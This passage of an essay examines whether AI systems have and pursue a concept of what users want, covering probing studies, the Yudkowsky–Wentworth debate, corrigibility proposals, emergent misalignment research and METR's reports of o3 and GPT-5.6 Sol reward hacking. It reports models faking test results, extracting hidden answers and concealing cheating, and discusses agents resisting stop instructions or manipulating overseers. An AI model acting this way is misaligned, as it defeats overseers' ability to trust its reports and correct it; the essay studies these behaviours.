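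To test this at scale, they generated 500 planning puzzles in five domains, such as stacking blocks or directing exploration vehicles. Each puzzle gave the model some of the user's goals, the real state of the world, the user's mistaken beliefs about it, and the steps the user expected the system to take. The model had to name all the user's goals.

Qwen3.5-27B did best. In the exploration puzzles it found 75 percent of the hidden goals, and it named the exact set in 56 percent of the puzzles. In a domain about satellites it named the exact set only 15 percent of the time. Gemma-4-26B did so between 8 and 32 percent of the time, depending on the domain. None of the models asked a question unprompted, though the prompt told them to name the goals, which gave them little reason to ask. In a second experiment, models were told to ask questions and another language model answered as the user.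 Results improved greatly in some domains.

The users in these puzzles are artificial, and a program chose their goals at random. Much of what people know about each other's wants is therefore useless here, and a low score is weak evidence about whether a model would understand a real person. But the puzzles do capture one real difficulty. The user's expected steps would have many effects, only some of which the user wants, and the steps alone may not show which. The engineer's repair, for example, would both correct the prices and slow down the checkout page. When the evidence doesn't settle which effects the user wants, the model has to ask, however good its concept of intent.

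### What a successful probe leaves open

A model may not use the information that a probe finds, and in three of Kwon's six models the replies often went against the sender's wish. The steering results suggest that something close to this information can influence the reply, but they are not conclusive, because steering only narrowly outperformed random directions.

The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the sender's wish, such as what she would react well to. In all 120 messages, the sender would be pleased to get what she wants, whether that is recognition or criticism, so a probe trained on them could not distinguish what she wants from what would please her. The distinction matters when an agent can hide a fault, because a user may then react well to work she does not want.

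An even broader property could play the same role. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements on contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, and asked whether it supported them. One direction explained 26 percent of the variation in the activations at a middle layer and closely tracked the model's verdicts. Steering along it also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. When the model checked simple facts about the order of letters in the alphabet, the direction that separated true statements from false ones was almost the same, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.995.

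Lu and colleagues call this the valence-assent axis, because it covers both "good" and "true", and they found a similar one in eight models. Pushing the model along it led the model to invent reasons for wrong answers, such as claiming that *i* precedes *h* to defend a wrong answer about which of two words came first alphabetically. A researcher who had trained separate probes for opinion, sentiment and truth might have reported three concepts where the model was mostly using one. Lu and colleagues point out that being able to decode a property doesn't prove that it has a separate representation.

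The direction Kwon found for a wish for recognition could likewise partly reflect general approval. The control for warmth is evidence against this, but the warmth of a message is not the same as how the model itself evaluates a statement. Kwon compared the intent direction with directions for warmth, offering feedback and typical opening words, but not with an approval axis like this one. Both studies used Qwen2.5-14B, so the comparison would be fairly easy to make.

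Even if the probe detects a wish, it only distinguishes between two wishes, and a model could represent that difference without having a general concept of what users want. A direction that separates "notice my work" from "criticise my work" can't show whether a customer wants a refund or an apology. Kwon tested three contrasts but trained a separate probe for each, and the contrasts are similar. People who want recognition, support or a chance to vent would all like someone to listen, while people on the other side of each contrast want something fixed. Even if a probe trained on one contrast worked on the other two, it might only be detecting whether someone wants to be listened to.

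### Looking for one variable across tasks

A better experiment would test the same thing in every task, which is whether the user wants a particular outcome. Each item would be a message followed by a sentence describing a possible outcome, such as "The customer gets a refund" or "The cake contains no nuts." A probe would use the model's activations after that sentence to classify the outcome as wanted or unwanted. Researchers would train the probe on some areas of life, such as shopping and cooking, and test it on others, such as software or travel. If the same direction in the activations also worked in the new areas, the model would probably have something like a general variable for wanting.

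The items would have to separate wanting from the properties that usually go with it. For the engineer who asked for passing tests because she wants working discount codes, a useful set might look like this.

| Possible result | Does she want it? | Would she be pleased by what she reads? |
|---|---|---|
| The codes charge the right amount, and the report says so | Yes | Yes |
| The codes are still wrong, but the report says all tests pass | No | Yes |
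| The repair has failed, and the report says so instead of hiding it | She wants to be told | No |
| The checkout page becomes slower, and the report says so | No, though she accepts it | Probably not |

A probe for approval would group the first two results together, while a probe for intent would separate them. The third is harder to classify because the user wants an honest report of an outcome she doesn't want. The test sentence would have to specify whether it refers to the report or the outcome.

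Some items should also involve two people. For example, one message could say that the engineer wants working code and her manager only wants a clean report. The probe's output should then depend on whose wish the question is about. A probe that had only learned which results sound desirable would give the same output for both. Other items would describe results that are good for the world, or that the model endorses, but that the sender doesn't want. These would show whether the probe was reading an axis like the one Lu and colleagues found.

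The test would then need an intervention. While the model considered two plans, researchers would push its activations towards "wanted" for one of them and see whether it chose that plan. They would use tasks that had played no part in finding the direction, just as Lu and colleagues found a direction using opinions and tested it on headlines. The push should change what the model does for the user, but not its answers about whether the plan is a good idea, whether a statement about the plan is true, or whether the user would be pleased with the report. Random pushes of the same strength should have a much smaller effect, with a wider gap than in Kwon's study.

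Researchers training a probe for what users want would first need labels that people agree on. They could ask several readers what each sender wanted and keep only the messages on which nearly all of them gave the same answer. That would leave out many messages whose senders had no settled view of what they wanted, but those have no right answer for a probe to find.

A positive result would be fairly convincing, because few other properties would pass all of these checks. A failure would be harder to interpret. The model might represent what the user wants in a form that no weighted sum can read, or use different layers for different tasks. It might also keep a separate summary for each kind of request, one for cakes and another for code, and still work well enough that users never notice.

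## Would a more capable or differently built AI keep the concept?

The models Kwon probed were fairly small and had learned from human writing. A system with far more computing power, or one that learns mostly from other data, might describe people in quite different terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument that it would.

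### From "utterly alien" to partly alien

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) lists reasons to expect that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. In item 33 he claims that an AI doesn't think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was the language model GPT-3, whose internal numbers nobody could read. He expected that their content would translate badly into human thought even if someone could read them.

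In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024), Wentworth takes this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis. He imagines an extreme case in which a faithful translation of human concepts would be too long to fit inside the AI. A do-what-I-mean goal is then impossible, because nothing in the system corresponds to the meaning of the operator's words. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would preserve whatever its own nearest concept covered, and might replace people with something that takes fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth thinks a milder version is more realistic, in which the translation fits but is so long that a designer would need great precision to install it. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10 to 20 percent.

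Yudkowsky replied the next day that he expects the overlap between human and AI concepts to depend on the kind of concept. He expects some overlap in concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, so he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the makeup of the mind that uses them.

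Yudkowsky's example is the category "easy to understand". People sort explanations into easy and hard by the effort they take, and that effort belongs to the reader rather than the explanation. An AI with nothing like effort might not have this category, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He allows that the category may be general enough for an AI to have some counterpart, but he calls human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, "heavily reflective".

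Another commenter, Martin Randall, noticed how much the two statements differ. Yudkowsky didn't present the later one as a change of mind, and he had already said he wasn't happy with the 2022 list, so perhaps neither statement expresses his view exactly.

The evidence available in 2024 was mixed. One commenter pointed to features extracted from large language models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that was related to features for Alcatraz and San Francisco. The lead author of a similar study of GPT-4 warned that such labels often mislead. The researchers had found a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to "stop", but it ignored most uses of the word and instead tracked phrases like "don't stop". The 16 million features they extracted from GPT-4 also left out so much that a model running on them alone would perform only about as well as one pretrained with a tenth of the computing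 power. Kwon's later probes found simple directions for some of the things users want, which is hard to reconcile with "utterly alien", but most of what happens inside these models remains unexplained.

### Where the five targets fall

Yudkowsky didn't say where "what the operator wants" falls on his scale. Its position depends on which of the five targets the phrase refers to.

The literal instruction depends on the conventions of English. A learner that never dealt with people might need the concept of an electron, but it wouldn't need these conventions. For a system that has to read and write text, though, they are part of the environment, and it can learn them without relying on its own makeup. The literal instruction is therefore a target near the predictive end of the scale.

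What the engineer meant is more reflective, because speakers leave out whatever they think is obvious, and "obvious" is much like "easy to understand". She doesn't tell the agent to leave the tests alone, because any colleague would take that for granted. An AI that finds different things obvious would have to learn what she takes for granted as a fact about her.

She wants customers to pay the right amount, which is mostly a state of the world. Any system that understands shops and prices can describe it, and even infants and chimpanzees roughly understand what it is to pursue a goal. But she also expects the agent to stay within reasonable limits, for example by not rebuilding the whole shop to correct one price, and "reasonable" is again a reflective concept.

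Approval need not be a reflective concept, even though it involves a feeling. An AI can predict a rater's approval without sharing the feeling, and each prediction can be checked against the actual rating. In item 20 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic errors, so the best way to predict their answers is to predict the errors too. A more capable AI should therefore have a more precise concept of approval, including which faults the rater will overlook.

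The most reflective target is what she would want after informed reflection. Identifying it requires deciding which changes of mind would be improvements, and people decide this using their own sense of what makes an argument good. This target is close to what Yudkowsky meant by human values. In 2022 he called the values people would reach by extrapolation "too weird and complicated" to teach an AI on the first try.

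### Can an outsider learn a reflective concept?

When a commenter, Eli Tyre, asked for examples in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, someone listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective concepts, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Randall disagreed about marriage. He said that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might hold that two people had never been married, while he would say they had. "What she meant" is at least as open to dispute as "married", so it probably has a reflective part too.

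One commenter replied that a reflective concept can be restated as a fact about the speaker. "Easy to understand" becomes "takes her little effort", which an AI can learn by observing which explanations she follows. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, thought he could learn to predict what an intelligent alien species finds easy, or what it values, without using the abilities he uses to reflect on himself. Primary school teachers do something similar when they predict which sums a six-year-old will find hard, although the teachers find all of them easy.

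This reply shows that a very different mind could acquire the concept, but not that it would. People need little information to represent "easy" because they can use their own minds to judge difficulty. A mind that works differently also has to store facts about human memory, attention and schooling. If its capacity is limited, it will store these facts only if they improve enough of its predictions. They probably would for a system that talks to millions of people, but perhaps not for one that designs proteins and occasionally receives an instruction.

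Lucius Bushnaq argued that the facts would often be worth storing because they help with prediction. Predicting anything that people strongly influence depends on what goes on inside them, and so do human values. He therefore expects an efficient model to represent those values fairly explicitly. He also thinks, with less confidence, that it would represent how someone's values would change with further thought. For example, when he watches his cousin grow up, he has some idea of what the cousin will care about later.

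That gives some hope for informed reflection as a target. But a predictor has reason to represent where the cousin will probably end up, which also depends on luck and the company he keeps, and may not be where careful thought would lead him.

Another commenter objected that what people pursue often differs from the values they profess. Bushnaq replied that a predictor would need both, because people use their professed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes in mathematics, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer, or the range of acceptable answers. The commenter agreed that a very capable AI would understand this, but argued that neither set of values is coherent enough to apply far outside ordinary circumstances.

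Bushnaq's argument is strongest for familiar requests, where people act on their wishes and talk about them. He didn't claim that an AI would adopt the values it represents. Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods can reliably make an AI pursue any chosen goal, and suspects that this doubt explains more of the disagreement than differing views about concepts do.

### Human science without human concepts

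David Jilk argued that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't use our science. It couldn't understand our books or equations, so it would have to rediscover electrons by experiment, and experiments can't run at the speed of a computer. It also couldn't manipulate people effectively, and might not recognise them as a threat. People would have decades, perhaps centuries, to unplug it. If it shared some of our concepts, Jilk thinks it could build on them until it understood both our science and our values, though he doesn't conclude that it would be aligned.

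This reply works well against the 2022 claim taken literally, but less well against the graded version, because physics textbooks depend much less on reflective concepts than instructions to an assistant do. A system could learn chemistry from us and still have no concept that closely matches "reasonable".

The point about manipulation also has a gap, because an AI could in principle influence people without representing their beliefs or wishes separately. Playing devil's advocate, Wentworth imagined an AI that could simulate the physical world in enormous detail, try out different sounds from its loudspeaker in the simulation, and then play the ones that achieved its goal. No real system can do this, but Moore and colleagues' experiments offer a weaker parallel, in which o3 was about as persuasive as people were while asking its targets almost no questions about what they wanted.

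Manipulation therefore requires predicting well how people react, which brings an AI closer to a concept of approval than to one of intent. Manipulation may also require some reflective concepts. Dukakis suggested that an AI without the concept "easy to understand" might fail to talk a guard into releasing it, because it would choose arguments too complex for the guard to follow.

### Learning human concepts early

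Joe Carlsmith gives a different reason to expect overlap in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that because developers pretrain current AI systems on a vast amount of human writing, the systems have to understand what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" very early, before later training shapes their behaviour.

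Carlsmith contrasts this with natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a precedent. Selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it could hardly have given them the explicit goal of doing so, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. An AI has the relevant concepts much earlier. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand helpfulness without being motivated by it, but thinks early understanding makes it more likely that such concepts will shape its motives. He also notes that researchers often find recognisable concepts inside current models, but he treats this evidence with caution because researchers are more likely to notice and report the concepts they recognise.

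The argument applies well to later systems that developers pretrain in the same way. Kwon found that models that had only been pretrained already distinguished between some of the things users want, so the concept doesn't seem to depend on training as an assistant. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks puts less pressure on a model to keep human concepts intact. But this training usually starts from a pretrained model, and if the tasks come as written instructions, a model that could no longer interpret them would score badly.

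Carlsmith doesn't claim that this makes AI systems human-like throughout. He thinks that if people understood how current systems make decisions, they might find the systems' motives quite strange, and that this strangeness could persist or grow in more powerful systems built with similar techniques. His point concerns motives more than concepts; for example, an AI could have an ordinary concept of honesty but a very odd reason for being honest.

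The argument is much weaker for systems that don't start with human text. In 2024, Wentworth's median guess was that AI needed one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer before it would take off. A new kind of system might first learn in simulated environments. It would still have a strong reason to learn from human writing later, as Jilk's argument suggests, but it would have to fit "what she meant" into concepts it had already formed.

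### What more computing power might change

*Alignment By Default* and the argument from prediction both depend on the AI having limited capacity. With more computing power, an AI might model people in finer detail and no longer need a summary like "what she wants".

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a student research paper, suggests that whether an AI would keep a human concept depends on the kind of concept. Concepts of everyday objects would probably survive, because there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use. Concepts from physics and mathematics are more likely to change, as they have since ancient Greece. Other concepts, like that of a pawn in chess, exist only because people needed them for a particular purpose. Intent doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because people recognise it in everyday behaviour, as they recognise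 dogs, but it also belongs to a theory of why people act, and a better theory could replace it.

In an AXRP interview, Armstrong illustrates how replacement could work by comparing the ideal gas laws, which relate a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, with a finer model that tracks individual atoms. The laws emerge as a statistical summary of the finer model if all the atoms are of one type, but the two models may match only roughly if there are several types. Armstrong proposes translating each model's descriptions into the other's terms and comparing the probabilities they give.

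A more detailed model might track which outcomes come to the engineer's mind, how tired she is and which colleague she imagines reading her message, instead of tracking her intent. If her intent can be calculated from these, the AI has lost only a convenient label. If it can't, the AI may have discovered that what people call her intent is several states that usually occur together. The theorems in *Natural Latents* suggest that extra detail alone wouldn't remove the information about her intent, but they don't cover an AI that predicts her far better than we do.

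The most extreme case is an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, much like the all-powerful simulator in the tree example. One commenter thought such an AI could easily work out what people would count as acceptable by predicting how a human would answer. Wentworth replied that it would have no reason to use human concepts, since its simulation would predict better than they would.

Another commenter thought the danger lay in situations with no person present. While the engineer is there, the AI's predictions about what she will accept concern a real person, so they can be right or wrong. When the AI acts alone, "would she accept this?" is a question about an imaginary situation, and its answer depends on whatever it learned to track in training. That might have been the movement of air in her office rather than her judgement, since the two would have matched as long as she was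 in the room. Dukakis replied that a system trained on text gets constant practice in turning its internal description into words, so this translation should be fairly reliable. However, that practice only covers situations like those in its training.

Simulating people as quantum fields would take an AI far too much computing power. The student paper points out that even moderately more detailed models of people take more resources to develop and run, but predicts that this will matter less as systems become more advanced. It may matter more than the paper predicts, because an AI with a thousand times the computing power will probably have more work to do with it, and whatever it uses to model the engineer's mood is unavailable for other tasks. More computing power also doesn't help with details the AI can't observe. If it sees only her messages, a short summary of her aims may remain about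 the best model it can build.

Another reason to expect some version of the concept to survive is that people explain themselves and each other in terms of what they want. An AI that predicts people therefore has to represent that idea, even if it has a better theory of its own. An anthropologist who doesn't believe in witches still has to learn whom the villagers would call a witch. Similarly, an AI with its own theory of the engineer could still predict what a competent colleague would say she meant, which is enough for most instructions.

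### Wants that come apart

Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind someone's goals break down in a new situation. For instance, the everyday idea of temperature has split into a quantity in physics and the feeling of heat or cold.

Armstrong's toy example for AI uses pictures of faces. Smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them, and the others have the word "sad". Because the word and the expression always match, an AI trained on these labels has no reason to distinguish them. If it later gains the ability to change the words, it can produce a sad face labelled "happy", but it can't tell from its training data whether its goal concerned the word or the face. Armstrong wants an AI that notices such a mismatch to generate several candidate goals.

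New data can show an AI that a split has occurred. In another example, each picture shows two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in each digit is a separate feature that would also fit the labels. Unlabelled pictures that mix a zero with a one show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately, but not which one the labels referred to.

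The five targets could similarly diverge in the engineer's case. A correct repair usually satisfies all five, but a more capable agent could produce one so complicated that she can't tell whether it serves her aim. She may never have considered how far to trust work she can't check.

Even a perfect copy of her concept might not help with such cases. In the slides for the talk *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences he describes as strong but underdefined. These loyalties were fairly easy to combine while Croatia was part of a communist Yugoslavia, but the nationalist would have had to choose between them when the country broke up in the early 1990s. Someone who knew him perfectly in 1985 might not have been able to say what he would want, because he had never needed to decide.

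Armstrong sees this as a difficulty, not as proof of failure. He doesn't think there is a true essence of human values for an AI to recover, so no theory guarantees that extending them will succeed or fail. One of his favourite successes is the extension of the American founders' statement that all men are created equal to votes for women. But this is an awkward model for an AI that follows intent, since he acknowledges that the result conflicts with what the founders intended.

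An AI needs some rule for ordinary novelty, since every day differs from all previous days in some way. Filan asked how an AI could know that someone who wants a high bank balance will still want one when the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a new length. Armstrong answered that it could assume a preference carries over unless there is evidence that the change matters. If several extensions of the preference are plausible, the AI can look for a compromise that does reasonably well on all of them. But he admitted that people use their own judgement to tell which changes matter. "Matters" is therefore a reflective concept too, and an AI with different standards might carry on through a change that would have made the engineer stop.

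### Wants that the AI helps to form

An agent's wording can influence a view the engineer hasn't formed yet, and a capable agent can predict how. Suppose it discovers that the discount codes will lose money in one region, a possibility she has never considered. It can describe this as a loss or as the price of winning new customers, and she might cancel the launch after reading one description but go ahead after reading the other. If so, the agent can't find out what she wants before telling her what it found.

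A weaker agent has less of this problem because it doesn't know how each description would affect her. Its wording may still influence her, but it can't choose a description for the effect it would have. Greater predictive ability therefore makes "what she wants" harder to use as a target, even if the agent's concept of wanting matches ours exactly.

The agent could serve only the wishes she had before it contacted her, but it would then ignore good reasons for her to change her mind. She also had no earlier wish about losses in that region. The agent could instead serve the wishes she would form after a neutral description, but people judge what is neutral partly by their own sense of what matters.

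Yudkowsky raises a related problem in the MIRI list. An AI rewarded by human operators can also get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them. He adds that operators are used to systems that aren't very dangerous, so their methods may fail when they oversee more powerful ones.

Armstrong describes corrigibility as an extension of the concept of a "well-intentioned assistant", which people already know from human examples. Good human assistants influence their employers too, and are usually expected to present both sides and not to take advantage of a bad mood. But these expectations developed between people of similar ability, where an employer has a fair chance of noticing manipulation. They could be extended in several ways to an assistant that can foresee the effect of each sentence. It could always give both descriptions, leave the description to someone else, or wait a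 few days before acting on a wish the engineer formed while talking to it. She may well prefer one of these, but a colleague should ask her, rather than the assistant.

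## Would having the concept make a do-what-I-mean goal easier to specify?

If an AI already has something close to our concept of what an operator wants, its designer only has to pick out that concept, instead of defining "what she means" in words that need defining themselves. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* compares this to meeting a stranger who speaks another language and points to two power outlets. Almost anyone would guess that he means power outlets rather than places to keep a screwdriver away from, although both ideas fit.

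Picking out a concept the AI already has takes far less information than defining one. If the AI has a million candidate concepts and each labelled example rules out half of those left, 20 examples are enough, since 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million. Another reviewer makes the more general point that a system that has learned from plenty of unlabelled data needs fewer labels afterwards, provided the labelled property is simple to express in terms of what the system has learned. But it always needs some labels, and somebody has to decide how they relate to what people want.

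The examples also have to distinguish between candidate concepts, such as what the engineer wants and what she approves of. When a repair is sound and the report on it is honest, she gets what she wanted and approves of the report, so the example can't show which concept the designer meant. Even after the designer has singled out the right concept, the AI still has to pursue it.

### A goal that refers to a person

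Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 list that it is very hard to give an AI the goal "maximise X, unless someone tells you to shut down", because X gives the AI a reason to avoid the shutdown. In *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, Seth Herd accepts this and suggests making "do what the operator means" the main goal, so that there is no separate X for an instruction to compete with.

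Such a goal works like the phrase "the current president", which refers to whoever holds the office at the time. If the engineer decides on Thursday that she no longer wants to launch on Friday, the agent's goal stays the same but now requires different actions. Herd sees this as a great practical advantage, because nobody has to settle in advance what would be good for humanity, and the operator can take her time and change her mind. He also expects the goal to correct itself as systems improve, because a more capable AI should be better at working out what she probably means and at noticing when it isn't sure.

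Herd admits that this leaves open whose meaning the AI should serve, since most people wouldn't want a very powerful system to answer to one person or one board of directors. His proposal also doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its designers chose. He still thinks developers are likely to pick this goal first because it is much easier to specify than the alternatives.

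Max Harms, whose 2024 essay series *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, objects that serving someone's wants is not the same as accepting their correction. Suppose the engineer sees an alarming log entry and tells the agent to stop. The agent knows that the entry is harmless and that stopping will delay a launch she has worked towards for a month. An agent whose goal is to bring about what she wants has a reason to carry on, or at least to argue, while one whose goal is to remain open to correction stops and then explains.

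How far this objection affects Herd's proposal depends on which of the five targets the goal refers to. When she types "stop", an agent that serves the meaning of her latest instruction will stop, but one that serves the aim behind all her instructions may not. Herd's wording, "doing what this guy means by what he says", is closer to the first. But the agent also needs some grasp of her aim, or it won't see why it shouldn't rewrite the tests.

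The distinction matters most when the agent is wrong about what she wants. Her corrections are valuable because they can fix that mistake, but an agent that obeys only the corrections it believes she really wants will judge them by the same mistaken beliefs.

### Leaving the selection to later training

In Wentworth's hopeful scenario, developers rely on ordinary training to select the right concept, without looking inside the network. They take a model that has already formed a simple representation of what people value and train it on a record of what people want, such as ratings. But any such record is only a proxy, and a learner can predict it best by modelling the raters, including their mistakes, which is not what the developers want the AI to aim at.

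Wentworth suggests that noisy ratings might help, because ratings that are noisy enough will be consistent with people's real values as well as with the process that produced them. The model already has a concept of those values, so it can score well by using it. Modelling the raters would score even better, but with luck the data will never be precise enough to train the model to do so. Its concept of human values would then serve as "a proxy for our proxy".

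The data have to be good enough to point to the real values but too poor to reveal how people collected the data. Wentworth warns that this window of data quality "may not even exist". He expects most training objectives to be so far from what people want that even a little data would expose the difference. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the AIs that seem to do roughly what people intended.

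The size of the window depends partly on how noisy the ratings are, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an ideal learner weighs two explanations of the engineer's ratings, that they track what she wants or that they track what pleases her. The explanations differ only on misleading ratings, where she approves of work that she wouldn't want if she understood it. If 10 percent of ratings are random slips, each misleading rating gives the approval explanation an average of 2.5 bits of support, where one bit doubles the odds. If 40 percent are slips, it gives only 0.12 bits. The learner switches to approval once the total support exceeds the extra bits needed to represent approval.

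| Ratings that are random slips | Extra cost of representing approval | Misleading ratings before approval wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 bits | about 390 |
| 40% | 1,000 bits | about 8,500 |
| 10% | 10 bits | about 4 |
| 40% | 10 bits | about 85 |

Noise delays the switch, as Wentworth suggests. But it also slows the learner in ruling out the other wrong concepts by the same factor, so the window doesn't grow relative to the amount of data needed. How difficult it is for the learner to represent approval matters much more. It may be very difficult if the learner has to build a model of the raters from scratch. If the learner formed a concept of approval during pretraining, it only has to select that concept, and a handful of misleading ratings is enough to make it switch. Real networks don't learn from evidence this neatly, so the numbers illustrate the argument and don't predict how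 a particular model will behave.

Wentworth put the chance that this training step works at 10 to 20 percent if the model has a simple representation of human values. He gave that condition a 70 percent chance, which makes the chance for the whole path 7 to 14 percent. He rounded this to about 10 percent and put the long-term chance at perhaps half that. The failure he most expected was that training would shape the system to look as if it worked when it didn't.

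These figures are for values. A simple representation is probably more plausible for intent, but that would improve the odds only a little. Even if a model were certain to have the concept, the training step would limit the total to 10 to 20 percent unless intent were also easier to train towards.

### Can a little training bring out a lot?

Experiments on language models support one part of this argument, that brief later training can draw on something pretraining has already built. An early example is *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Developers usually teach a pretrained model to follow instructions by training it on pairs of instructions and good responses. Hewitt and colleagues trained on 1,030 responses without the instructions, so the model never saw which request each response answered.

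They then had another language model compare its answers with those of a normally trained copy, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The model trained on responses alone won 43.3 percent of the comparisons, while the same model with no further training won 2.4 percent. The pretrained model seems to have already encoded which responses suit which instructions. In 80 percent of cases, it gave a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to a different instruction, slightly more often than the normally trained model did.

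Even training on one narrow task had some of this effect. Models trained only to write poems or solve school maths problems won about 23 percent of comparisons and wrote ordinary biographies or recipes when asked. Training on chess games had no such effect.

This is encouraging for a designer who hopes to select a concept instead of teaching it, but a model can follow instructions without having a goal of doing what someone means. Hewitt and colleagues also wrote three simple rules by hand, which gradually raised the chance of ending the text, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. The pretrained model combined with these rules won 24.4 percent of comparisons. Much of the gain may therefore come from getting the model to answer and then stop instead of continuing the text.

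The models were also small ones from 2023 and early 2024. Llama-2-7B may have seen examples of instructions in pretraining, although the results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers hadn't deliberately included any.

### When narrow training shifts a broad trait

Later work found that narrow training can also change a model's character. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on insecure code began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf's summary of their results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained on 6,000 examples would praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48.

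Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. The apparent purpose of the person supplying the code was different, so the original training seems to have changed something more general than how the model writes code.

Nadaf proposes that it changed the model's picture of who is speaking, and tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He first had the model process the same responses twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the same speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the introduction. The differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects, including code and sports.

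Nadaf then trained the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations throughout training. None of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7 percent when nothing was removed. Removing random directions instead had no effect. He also added the directions to the activations of a model that had never had the harmful training, and at the highest strength 45.4 percent of its answers were misaligned.

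In this case, later training does seem to have selected something the model already had. In a related finding, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Several problems limit what we can conclude from this. Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant, so the directions may not come from pretraining. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour at all. When he trained his own copies on the two versions of the code, those trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on the other version (4.5 to 8 percent, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent). The contrast between the two purposes appeared only in measurements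 of the first training step.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), narrow data consistently has broad effects across model families and sizes, but researchers still disagree about why. The measured rates also change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

The results are both encouraging and worrying for a do-what-I-mean goal. If a few thousand examples can shift a model towards "reckless speaker", other examples might shift it towards "someone who is trying to do what the user means". But nobody had intended the model to praise dictators, and the training data contained no such praise. Training selected whichever broad trait made the examples likely, and the designers learned which trait it was only by testing the model afterwards.

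### Breaking rules whose purpose the model can state

The clearest evidence that a model can understand intent without following it comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The report describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 had to write fast code whose output a scoring program would compare with the correct answer. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The code also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly.

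METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user intended, so misunderstanding explains some cases.

Asking o3 afterwards doesn't show that it considered the user's intention while planning, because a model might recognise a problem only when someone raises it. METR found some evidence against this explanation when it examined, with OpenAI's help, samples of the reasoning o3 writes before acting. The flagged samples contained explicit reasoning about how to exploit the tests.

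Explicit instructions hardly helped either. METR ran another task 20 times with each of several added instructions, such as not to cheat or to solve the task in the intended way, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that o3 may have recognised the scenario as contrived, or seen the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are fair.

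METR detected cheating in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see exactly how the scoring worked. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a comparable way.

More capable models still have this problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test setup, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

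The cheating was so common that METR could not measure the model's ability. METR usually estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a human would need. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

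Sol's high rate of cheating doesn't by itself show that it understood the rules it broke. Its attempts to hide the cheating are some evidence that it did, since a system has little reason to hide something unless it has some representation of an observer who would object. The Sol results are weaker evidence of understanding than the earlier o3 results, but stronger evidence that the behaviour persists.

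Kwon found a similar gap in much smaller models, which often ignored a wish that a probe could read from their activations. Those models may just have had a habit of offering feedback, whereas the models in METR's tests could get a higher score by departing from the user's intention. METR points out that its tasks are probably more like those used to train models to earn high scores than like those used to train them to follow instructions. The models may therefore have learned to pursue a score whenever one is available.

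### Why approval is such a strong rival

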